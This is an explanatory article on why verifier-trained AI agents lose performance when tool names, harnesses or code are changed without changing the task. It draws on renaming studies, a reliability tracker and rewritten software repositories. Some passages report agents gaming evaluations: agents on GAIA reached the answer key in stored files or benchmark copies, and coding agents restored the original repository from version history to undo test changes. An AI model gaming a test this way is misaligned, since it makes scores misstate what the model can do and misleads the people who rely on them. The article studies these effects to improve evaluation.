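# Agents that pass their tests but fail when the environment changes slightly

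## What a verifier checks, and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Agents answer customers' questions, search the web and repair software. Developers often train and grade them with a verifier, a program that checks whether a run succeeded. For example, it may run tests on the agent's code or inspect a database after the agent stops. Developers usually train and grade an agent in the same environment, with one fixed set of tools.

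Some agents that score well in a test environment fail in a slightly changed copy of it. Renaming a tool, regrouping an interface or rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can make them fail tasks they used to solve. Researchers disagree about what causes this drop and how large it is. Some attribute it to training on a single interface, while others think capable agents hardly show it. Others blame the checks, which may be too weak for the original scores to mean much. All three views depend on what a passing score is evidence of.

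### A refund, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund on order 4417. The model receives this request along with a tool schema, which lists the available tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. The shop's schema has three tools: find_order looks up an order by its number, refund_order returns a given amount to the customer, and send_message writes to the customer.

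The model begins by writing a call to find_order with the number 4417. A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), runs the agent's actions, passes back the results and manages how much of the history stays in the model's context. Here the harness returns the order record, which shows a delivered kettle and a payment of €38. The model then calls refund_order with the order number and the amount, the database records the refund, and the agent sends a short apology and stops. The verifier then compares the database with the expected final state, in which order 4417 has a refund of €38 and every other order is unchanged. The run earns a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

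Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the same loop in symbols. At step t the model produces an action a_t, given the instruction and the sequence of earlier actions and observations (a_0, o_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}). The environment then returns a new observation o_t. The loop ends when the agent completes the task or runs out of turns, and the whole run receives a single reward between 0 and 1. Each observation stays in the history and influences all later actions. An early disturbance can therefore compound along the run, as Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out, whereas a text classifier's mistake on one input does not affect the next.

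The score also depends on the harness, so a benchmark result describes the model and harness together. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, ran three Qwen models on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a widely used tool-calling benchmark. The models scored about 6 to 8 points higher when the harness kept the history as separate messages in the model's own chat format than when it pasted the same history into a single user message.

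Verifiers differ in how much of a run they inspect. The shop's verifier checks only the final database. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter one in its experiments, which passes a run only if the executed actions exactly match a reference list. Neither kind records why the agent chose a tool. A poorly designed verifier can also pass wrong work, for example if it ignored the refund amount, but the problem described below arises even with a verifier that makes no errors.

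### Learning from recordings, learning from rewards

Developers have two main ways to train an agent for an environment like the shop. In trajectory imitation, which papers call trajectory-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), a stronger "teacher" model works through the tasks. Developers may filter its runs, and the target model then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard part of current agent training. It also notes that when developers record the runs in the environment later used as the test, the model has already seen the test's exact tool names and call formats.

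Verifier training needs no teacher. The model attempts the tasks itself, the verifier scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Papers call this RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or reinforcement fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise is

J = E[R(run)],

where R(run) is the verifier's reward for one run and E is the average over the runs that the model would produce on the training tasks. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the model's success rate. Nothing else about the runs enters the formula.

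To climb J, the training algorithm has to decide which runs to encourage. A popular choice is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced for the model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to estimate how well a run ought to go. GRPO instead samples a group of runs on the same task and compares them with each other. Each run gets an "advantage":

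advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the kettle refund. Three pay back €38, and the fourth swaps the two digits and pays back €83. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts pass. With k = 3 and G = 4, that is √3/4, or about 0.43. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.25/0.43, or about +0.58, and the failing attempt has an advantage of −0.75/0.43, or about −1.73.

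GRPO applies a run's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The update makes each passing run somewhat more likely and the failing run much less likely, regardless of which step mattered. Bay and Yearick show that this update points from the average failing run toward the average passing run, so features that all the runs share drop out. In the kettle example, all four runs called refund_order. If they did so in the same context, the three pushes of +0.58 and the one of −1.73 cancel, and the model learns something about copying amounts but nothing about how to choose a refund tool.

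### Equal rewards, different policies

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. Two different policies could do equally well in the shop. The reading policy reads the tool descriptions and picks the tool that fits what the customer needs. The memorising policy has learned to call "refund_order" when a customer complains about broken goods, whatever the schema contains. In the training environment, both make the same calls and leave the database in the same state. Both earn a reward of 1 on every task, so J is the same for both.

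Then the shop renames refund_order to issue_credit. The tool's description, arguments and effect on the database stay the same, so the same verifier still applies. The reading policy finds issue_credit in the tool list and calls it, but the memorising policy calls refund_order and the harness returns an error because that tool no longer exists. Unless the agent recovers from the error, the customer gets no refund and the run scores 0. The memorising policy had learned a shortcut, a habit that succeeds only because of an incidental feature of the training environment.

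More training in the original shop would not fix this. When all four sampled runs pass, every reward equals the group mean of 1, so the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all 0, and the advantage formula gives 0/0. Standard GRPO sets the advantage to zero in that case, according to *ExTra* (2026). The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation, so its advantage is also zero. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which holds the model close to a reference copy of itself, and *ExTra* notes that only this term still acts when every run in a group gets the same reward. It pulls the model toward the reference copy, however that copy behaves, and provides no information about tool descriptions.

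*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty. It also discards any task on which every run passes or every run fails, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. This filtering makes better use of each update, but it doesn't correct the memorising policy, because that policy's successes are among the discarded runs.

Unanimous groups are common once a model is good at its tasks. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a model that passes with probability p produces a unanimous group of G runs with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, so at a 95% success rate about 81% of groups of four carry no signal. Liu, Qian and colleagues saw much the same when training tool-calling models, where only around a fifth of the tasks gave any signal. Through most of training, if every run solved a task in one pass through the data, the probability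 that it stayed solved in the next was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn ones.

Trajectory imitation has the same limitation. The teacher's recording contains the string "refund_order", and a model can predict that string equally well from the tool's description or from habit. Gu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score on the original interface cannot distinguish what they call semantic learning from an interface shortcut.

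The zero advantage applies to one task at a time. Updates from other tasks change the same parameters, so they may accidentally shift the policy toward or away from reading tool descriptions. The argument also assumes a fixed environment. If the training tasks came from two shops with different names for the refund tool, a policy that knew only one name would fail in one of them. When some runs in a group there found the right tool and others didn't, the advantage would favour the runs that did. The argument establishes only that a perfect score is compatible with both reading and memorising, not that real agents memorise. A model that could already read tool descriptions before this training may go on doing so, though Gu and colleagues report signs of memorising in agents trained by imitation.

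This worry is older than language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Test images with the old arrangement could not have revealed this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models differing only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, could score alike on held-out data and still behave differently under stress tests. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that can generate as many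 levels as needed. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 99.4 on those levels and 66.6 on new ones, while agents trained on 16,000 levels scored 98.0 and 97.8. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost all of a wider collection of games, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Unlike language-model agents, the networks in these studies had no tool descriptions to read. Researchers now study the question in language-model agents, but Xi and colleagues observe that most evidence for the benefits of verifier training still comes from tests in the training environment.

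### Measuring the loss

A variant is a changed copy of an environment, which researchers use to retest the agent. The drop is the agent's score in the original environment minus its score in the variant. If the shop's agent completes 90 of 100 refunds before the renaming and 60 after it, the drop is 30 points. A negative drop means the agent did better in the variant. Gu and colleagues define their gap the same way but report the variant score minus the original score in their results, so a figure of −30 there is a drop of 30 points.

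A drop is also different from the gain from training. Suppose the untrained model completes 40 refunds in the original shop and 38 in the renamed one, while the trained agent completes 90 and 60. The trained agent drops much more, but it still completes 22 more refunds than the untrained model in the renamed shop. Xi and colleagues mostly report this kind of gain, the improvement over the untrained model in environments that were absent from training. The untrained model's small drop suggests that the new name did not make the task much harder.

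A small drop in score may be noise. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that multi-turn BFCL scores varied by up to about 3 points across ten random seeds, even with the environment unchanged. Because the harness also affects scores, a comparison means little unless the experimenter runs the original and the variant in the same harness and repeats both.

An agent can also score as well on a variant as on the original test without understanding the task, because a variant exposes only the shortcuts it breaks. Geirhos and colleagues make this point with their example of stars and moons. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a network could also have sorted the images by counting white pixels. A test that varied the size of the shapes would catch that rule but not a rule based on position. Likewise, an agent that still succeeds after a tool is renamed may depend on the order of the tool's arguments.

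### What can change

Lv and colleagues sort changes by whether they affect the request, the tools, what the tools return, or the whole domain. They distinguish tools that are renamed, tools that keep their name but do something different, and tools that are merged, split or made to depend on each other in a new order. The changes to what a tool returns include a new format, an explicit error, an empty answer without any warning, and a message that redirects the agent to another tool. When the domain changes, the requests, tools and returned data are all new, and only the underlying structure of the problem stays the same.

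Any of these kinds of change can be task-preserving or not, and what a drop in performance means depends on which it is. A change is task-preserving if the same underlying actions still solve the task and the same verifier still applies.

| Where the change falls | Task-preserving | Not task-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The customer adds three sentences about the weather | The customer leaves out the order number |
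| The tools | refund_order becomes issue_credit, with the same description | refund_order now only files a claim for a human to approve |
| What tools return | find_order returns a table instead of JSON, a structured data format | find_order returns an error or an empty string |
| The whole domain | None: the actions and the verifier are new | The agent moves to a library and has to cancel fines |

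Liu, Tan and colleagues use a strict test of whether a change preserves the task. They treat a tool schema as one of many ways to present the same set of actions. For every rewritten schema, they build an adapter that translates the agent's calls back into calls on the original tools. They accept the schema only if a reference solution, after translation, reproduces the original actions. Because the tasks and the reachable database states stay fixed, a difference in success comes from the presentation alone.

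A task-preserving rewrite can still make the task harder. Some of their rewrites split one call into several, with a call to open a transaction, one for each argument and one to commit. The underlying action is the same, but the agent has more chances to make a mistake. A rename can also be unfair if it hides what a tool does. If the shop replaced refund_order with a meaningless code and deleted the description, the old action would still work, but no agent could know which tool performed it. Gu and colleagues avoid this by keeping detailed descriptions when they replace names with arbitrary symbols.

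Faults and gaps in information need separate treatment. *AgentPerturb* (2026) divides them into missing, redundant and incorrect information, and requires that the goal stay the same and that at least one path to completion remain. Redundant information can be task-preserving, as with the customer who mentions the weather. Missing or incorrect information often calls for actions that the original task did not need. If the customer omits the order number, a good agent asks for it or searches by name; if find_order returns nothing, the agent has to notice and try something else. An agent may fail here because it never learned to recover from such problems, even if it memorised nothing about the original interface. Lv and colleagues also include cases with no solution, in which the right response is to refuse. A verifier that checks only whether order 4417 shows a refund would mark that refusal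 as a failure.

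## The view that training on one interface teaches shortcuts

Some researchers think the drop occurs because training on a single interface teaches agents to depend on its tool names. The most direct evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who compared agents trained with and without trajectory imitation after changing little more than the action names.

The agents with the worst losses in their tests belong to the AgentLM family, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AgentTuning*. They collected runs in six environments, mostly from GPT-4, kept 1,866 that were successful or nearly successful, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and trained Llama 2 chat models on the result. AgentLM improved in the six environments and in others absent from its training, and it made fewer basic mistakes, such as formatting errors. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the training had brought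 out abilities the model already had and had not caused overfitting. But the tests in *AgentTuning* kept each environment's usual action names. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent has only two actions, search and click, and all 351 WebShop training runs used them.

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) reported an early sign of trouble after rewording the actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, without changing their meaning. The researchers tested Agent-FLAN, a successor to the AgentLM recipe, which they had rebuilt on Llama 3 8B with ALFWorld runs in its training data. Its success rate was 67.2% with the original wording and between 21.6% and 52.2% with four rewordings. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a general chat model, scored 22.4% with the original wording and between 17.9% and 24.6% with the rewordings. Under the most harmful rewording, Agent-FLAN did no better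 than the chat model, but under the mildest it still did almost three times as well.

### How PIPE renames the actions

Gu and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general protocol called PIPE. For each environment, they choose two replacements for every action name. The first is a synonym, so "search" and "click" might become "find" and "press". Several reviewers check that each synonym keeps the meaning and makes the action neither easier nor harder. The second replacement is a meaningless symbol such as z1 or z2.

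A layer of software between the agent and the environment then puts the new names into the instructions and into whatever the environment returns. When the agent writes press[xx-large], the layer translates this into click[xx-large] before passing it on, so the environment runs unchanged, with the same tasks and scoring. If the agent uses an old name, the layer rejects the call and returns an error. Each agent attempts the tasks with the original names, with the synonyms and with the symbols.

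The protocol covers 16 environments, six from the benchmark collection AgentBench and ten from another, AgentGym. Their tasks include shopping, household chores, databases, science experiments and word games. Two environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, appear in both collections.

The renaming is cleaner in some environments than in others. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, PIPE changes only the labels that introduce the agent's thoughts and actions (ACTION becomes MOVE) and leaves the household actions alone. In TextCraft, a crafting game, PIPE replaces the words wherever they occur, including in ordinary sentences. In the symbol version, the agent therefore reads that it can "z1 an object", which removes part of the explanation along with the name. A few synonyms are also loose, such as "rinse" for "flush" in the science environment.

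### What trained agents lose

On AgentBench's WebShop, the score of the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM (which Gu and colleagues label 14B) fell from 61.2 to 4.44 with synonyms and to 3.08 with symbols. The larger AgentLM-70B also did worse in the Database environment, where its score fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13.3 with symbols. Scores barely changed for most models that weren't trained to imitate trajectories.

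In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) separately report the same collapse. When they renamed WebShop's two actions to "find" and "press", AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. After further training to act consistently under different action names, the model scored 76.0 with the synonyms, so the renamed task was well within its abilities.

Another of their results shows that an unfamiliar name is not always enough to make these agents fail. Without further training, AgentLM-7B still scored 75.7 when neutral identifiers like function_01 replaced both names. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.08 that Gu and colleagues report for z1 and z2. The two teams used models of different sizes and may have presented the new names differently.

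AgentLM is also an old model, and comparing it with unrelated models such as GPT-5-mini doesn't separate the effect of imitation from their other differences. The AgentGym experiments are a better test because Gu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 3 models, each with and without trajectory imitation. They also tested three OpenAI models. "Untrained" below means only that a model had no trajectory imitation training. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each group.

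| Environment | Agents | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 7 untrained | 39–66 | 36–75 | 30–68 |
| SciWorld | 4 trained | 81–86 | 53–67 | 51–60 |
| WebShop | 7 untrained | 2–28 | 3–20 | 4–16 |
| WebShop | 4 trained | 86–89 | 51–84 | 75–85 |
| TextCraft | 7 untrained | 42–95 | 43–91 | 24–94 |
| TextCraft | 4 trained | 54–73 | 51–67 | 40–77 |

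The SciWorld results support the view best. Averaged over the two variants, the trained agents' scores dropped by 21 to 31 points, while the untrained models' changes ranged from a 7-point drop to a 9-point gain. Every trained agent beat every untrained model with the original names, but after the renaming, one untrained model beat all four trained agents in both variants.

In WebShop, the agents kept much more of the benefit of training. One trained agent fell from 86 to 51 with synonyms, still far above the best untrained model's original score of 28. The others lost less than 10 points. These agents had evidently learned a good deal about shopping from imitation, as well as the words "search" and "click". In TextCraft, two of the trained agents did slightly better with the garbled symbol instructions than with the originals.

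The untrained models' small drops in WebShop are weak evidence of stability, because a model that starts at 2 points can't lose 30. SciWorld is more informative because the untrained models' scores there started high enough to fall substantially. Some untrained models lost a lot elsewhere. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 on AgentBench's WebShop when symbols replaced the names, so imitation on the test environment cannot be the only cause of such failures.

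Imitation also does not always produce a large drop. Agent-FLAN lost little in several AgentBench environments, although it collapsed on WebShop. Its makers rewrote the training runs as ordinary chat, which might be a safer way to present them. But the results from Fu and colleagues are evidence against calling Agent-FLAN robust, since their version of it lost between 15 and 46 points when they reworded the ALFWorld actions themselves.

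Gu and colleagues have since softened their claim. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, they wrote that imitation substantially amplifies the use of interface shortcuts. In the ICML conference version, they write that it "can amplify" reliance on the training interface and that the sharp losses occur "in several environments".

### Calling actions that no longer exist

An agent could score lower because it still uses the old names, or because it understands the new ones but makes other mistakes. To find out which, Gu and colleagues looked at what the agents wrote.

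In one WebShop run, the agent must find a men's dress shirt that meets several requirements. Its instructions list only "find" and "press" as valid actions. To select a filter, the agent writes click[delft] and gets an error that "click" is invalid and it should use "press". It then writes click[xx-large] and gets the same error. In an ALFWorld run, an agent looking for a CD writes "go to desk 1", is told to use "navigate to", and then writes "go to drawer 1". In both runs, the correct action name was in the instructions and in the error message.

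These runs are typical of some environments. In SciWorld, the trained agents made between 3.7 and 14.3 calls to old names per task, depending on the model and variant. The same models without imitation training made at most 0.15. The trained version of Gemma 3 4B also made about 5.5 such calls per task in ALFWorld with synonyms, and about 4 per task in WebShop. In Wordle and a maze game, no agent made any.

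The environment for writing database queries is an exception. In its synonym version, PIPE changes the label "sql" at the start of a code block to "query". Gemma 3 4B still used the old label almost seven times per task before training, far more than after. That label is common in ordinary programming text, so the habit probably comes from the model's general training.

When asked how many medals the United States had won, an agent in the Database environment answered "Total", the heading of the relevant column, without running a query. It then invented two more questions from the user and answered them the same way. Gu and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the interaction format. A preference for old names does not explain this failure, which may be part of why Database scores fell so far.

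### The Interface Reliance metric

PIPE forbids the original action names, so it measures whether an agent can work without them. To measure whether an agent prefers them, Gu and colleagues give it instructions that list each action under both its original name and its synonym, which do the same thing. In the refund example, the agent could call either refund_order or issue_credit.

For an environment with K tasks, Interface Reliance is

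IR = exp[ (1/K) Σₖ log( (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ) ],

where oₖ is the number of times the agent uses original names in task k, and sₖ is the number of times it uses synonyms. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 indicates no overall preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent uses the original names roughly three times as often in a typical task.

The formula is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme tasks. Agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so a long task can have twenty calls to one name and none to the other. Suppose an agent calls the original name twenty times in one task and the synonym once in another. The two ratios are 21/1 and 1/2. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost entirely because of the long task, while their geometric mean is about 3.2.

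An agent might also favour whichever name comes first in the instructions, so Gu and colleagues run all the tasks twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, and combine the results.

| Model | SciWorld, before → after imitation | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | Wordle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.99 → 4.37 | 1.03 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
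| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 2.65 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 → 3.94 | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

In SciWorld, all four models leaned toward the synonyms before imitation training and strongly preferred the original names afterwards. This is good evidence that the training changed their preference, because the underlying model is the same before and after. In Wordle, preferences changed little.

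The metric is a poor guide to the size of the drop, though. AgentLM-13B has an IR of 1.00 on AgentBench's WebShop, where it lost more than 90% of its score after the renaming. An IR of 1 can mean that an agent chooses freely between the names, but an agent that always takes the first name on the list also gets 1, because the two runs cancel out. So does an agent that makes no valid calls, because the ratio is then α/α. The study's highest IR, 15.5 for AgentLM-13B on AgentBench's ALFWorld, reflects attachment to an output format rather than to the names of household actions, because PIPE changes only the labels for thoughts and actions there.

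### How the habit develops

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the agent runs used to train AgentLM and tested it after each pass to see when reliance appears. In Database, the score with the original names rose early on while the scores with new names fell, and IR went up. With more training, the scores in the variants recovered and IR declined a little. In the Operating System environment, where the agent types shell commands, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly with symbols. In a similar SciWorld experiment with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, a large gap between original and variant scores lasted through all eight passes.

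A developer who watches only the original score would miss this, and could stop training when the agent is most brittle. Developers also can't rely on more training to remove the habit, since it helped in Database but not in SciWorld.

Gu and colleagues think the number of tools matters. SciWorld's 2,120 training runs cover 26 actions, whereas the query-writing environment has 3,000 runs for a single action format. They call an environment "high-pressure" when an agent has to learn many tools from limited data, so that memorising the strings is the easier option. They suggest either simpler training runs that focus on a few tools at a time and introduce new ones in stages, or more and longer runs for each tool.

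This view is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing environments that differ in many other ways, and some of the paper's own results don't fit. The Weather environment has 19 tools and only 311 runs, or about 16 runs per tool compared with SciWorld's 82, yet its trained agents almost never called a tool by its old name. AgentBench's WebShop has two actions and 351 runs, and it produced the worst collapse. An experiment that varied the number of tools within one environment would be a fairer test.

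These agents all learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning may not have the same effect. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv and colleagues found that agents made fewer calls to old tool names after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

### Habits that go beyond names

Agents can also pick up assumptions about how the harness works. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act by writing short Python programs. Some harnesses keep the program's variables from one turn to the next, and others erase them. In the main task, the agent inspects items with hidden properties and then picks the most valuable set under a weight limit. The task is solvable in both kinds of harness, and the instructions tell the agent which kind it is in.

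May and colleagues collected a successful teacher run in each harness for each of 1,000 tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the runs from each harness and tested both copies in both harnesses, on 25 new tasks. They also varied how many tool calls the agent could make in one turn. The scores are fractions of the best possible value.

| Variables in training | Variables in the test | Limit of 25 calls per turn | Limit of 80 calls per turn |
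|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Kept | Erased | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Erased | Erased | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Erased | Kept | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Erasing variables makes the task harder to organise, so some loss is unsurprising when an agent trained to keep them has them erased. The last two rows are more telling, because keeping variables takes nothing away from an agent that learned to work without them, yet its score fell by more than half. The difficulty of working with erased variables can't explain that loss, though some of it may come from the instructions and worked examples in the prompt, which also changed.

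The opposite mismatch did more harm when the limit on calls was lower. With a limit of 80 calls, the agent that expected its variables to survive could usually inspect every item again within one turn. It kept most of its score but used 4.4 times as many tokens as it did when the variables were kept. With a limit of 25, the harness cut off the inspection partway and erased the partial results, and the agent started again from the beginning of the list. About 96% of its inspections repeated items it had already seen.

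## The view that capable agents lose little

So far, most agents with large losses have been small or old models trained by imitation on a few environments. Today's agents mostly run on much larger general models, which have presumably met many tools under many different names, so they should depend little on the word one shop uses for a refund. In the renaming experiments of Gu and colleagues, most general models without such narrow imitation training kept nearly all of their scores, though GPT-5-mini did not.

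Researchers rarely defend this view outright. It is mostly an interpretation of data from papers with other conclusions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond to a similar objection, that measuring reliability is redundant once an agent is capable enough. They disagree with it, but some of their own results are among the best evidence that capable agents lose little.

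### Faults, reformatted tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The team kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

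After measuring each agent's accuracy under normal conditions, they measured it again under three kinds of disturbance:

- **Faults:** tool calls fail with simulated errors, such as a refused login, at a fixed rate of 0.2.
- **Structural changes:** the tools use different naming conventions, data formats and response formats.
- **Reworded prompts:** GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each task's instructions.

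Each disturbance has its own robustness score,

R = min(accuracy with the disturbance / original accuracy, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% has an R of 0.90, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%, although the first loses 8 points and the second loses 2. The drop in points is the original accuracy multiplied by (1 − R). Capping R at 1 hides any gains. It also prevents lucky runs from offsetting unlucky ones, so an agent that the disturbance doesn't affect will tend to score slightly below 1.

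The structural score is the closest to the renaming tests in the previous section, whereas faults are not task-preserving.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the current scores for all 15 agents, combined across the two benchmarks. Grouped by original accuracy, their ranges are:

| Original accuracy | Agents | Faults | Structural changes | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 5 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.84–0.95 |
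| 40–70% | 7 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Below 30% | 3 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.83–0.91 |

The five most accurate agents lost at most 6% of their accuracy to structural changes and at most 5% to faults. Rewording requests reduced their accuracy by 5% to 16%, and it was the most harmful of the three disturbances for 13 of the 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handled real technical failures better than rephrased requests. GPT-4o may have occasionally dropped an important detail when paraphrasing, which could explain some of the loss.

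Individual agents don't always follow the pattern. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports no loss from faults or rewording, but a structural score of 0.919, which is a drop of about 6 points from the original accuracy of 79.5%. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and scores of 1.000 for faults, 0.894 for structure and 0.872 for rewording, so accuracy fell by about 6 points with structural changes and 8 with rewording. However, one task out of 26 is almost 4 points, so each of these drops amounts to about two tasks.

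Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, which covers 12 agents, gives the clearest sign that capability protects an agent. The six agents with an accuracy above 35% averaged 0.98 for faults, 0.98 for structure and 0.90 for rewording, while the six weaker agents averaged 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72. The differences are small in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers 13 agents. The seven stronger agents averaged 0.97 for structure and 0.92 for rewording, and the other six averaged 0.93 and 0.90.

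Both tables cover fewer agents than the current tracker and probably predate a correction to the GAIA tests. Princeton found that agents could reach the answer key, either in a file stored with the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and has since blocked access to both. An agent that looks up the answer will find it however the question is worded, so some of the stronger agents' stability on GAIA may come from looking up answers.

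Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability, and that greater capability does not automatically make agents more reliable. But their overall reliability score averages robustness with consistency, which measures whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike, and predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. In the current tracker, robustness ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, consistency from 0.69 to 0.84 and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84. Most of the shortfall is therefore in consistency and predictability, and the team reports that robustness generally improves with model size. *AgentPerturb* also finds that capability and robustness are correlated.

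The near-perfect scores for faults and structure may also reflect the tests more than the agents. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tried only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They also ran each benchmark in a single harness. Even new models lose points when developers regroup the same tools.

### Repositories rewritten at random

A second body of evidence for the view comes from coding agents. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on software repositories that were rewritten without changing what the programs do. The agents had to fix real issues that users had reported, taken from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The verifier runs two sets of tests, one that fails until the agent fixes the issue and one that passes from the start and must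 keep passing.

The team wrote 14 transformations. Some resemble a developer's routine edits, such as swapping the two branches of an if-else statement, renaming a local variable or flipping a comparison. Others add clutter, such as double negations, code that never runs or strings split in two. Two transformations add decoys that use words from the issue. If the issue mentions a method called refund_total, the rewritten repository may contain an extra method with that name that nothing calls. An agent searching for that name will find the unused method.

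A random generator combines these transformations into variants:

1. It picks three of the 14 transformations.
2. For each one, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the reference solution edits.
3. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation applies.

The decoys use at most five words from the issue and ten files per word. Without this limit, agents often noticed the changes and restored the original repository from its version history. The generator gets no feedback from the agent, so it doesn't search for the variants that do the most damage. Mahmud and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what a deliberate adversary could achieve.

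Even small edits can change how a large program behaves. Replacing a + b with b + a is harmless if both are numbers, but it changes the result if they are pieces of text. To check the transformations, the team applied each one everywhere it fitted in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, none of which changed outcome. They also ran the issue's own tests on every variant before giving it to an agent, and discarded the variant if any result had changed. These checks are strong evidence that the transformations preserve behaviour, though untested behaviour could still differ.

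To separate the effect of the rewrites from ordinary variation between runs, Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original version of each issue and once on each of 20 variants. Across 54 issues, four models and two harnesses, that makes 17,280 runs. The table averages over the four models, which were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Harness | Original success rate | Drop |
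|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.7 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

Overall, the success rate fell by an average of about 2 points, from about 81%. This drop is far smaller than AgentLM's collapse after two actions were renamed.

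The small drop is real, though. Of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, 13 did worse on the variants. The loss was statistically significant in six, compared with about one expected by chance. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

Successful runs also cost more on SWE-bench Verified in all eight combinations, by as much as 23.0%, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. In most combinations the agents took in more text at each step, which fits with longer files and more reading. On SWE-bench Pro, the cost of successful runs rose clearly only in OpenCode.

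### How agents go wrong in rewritten code

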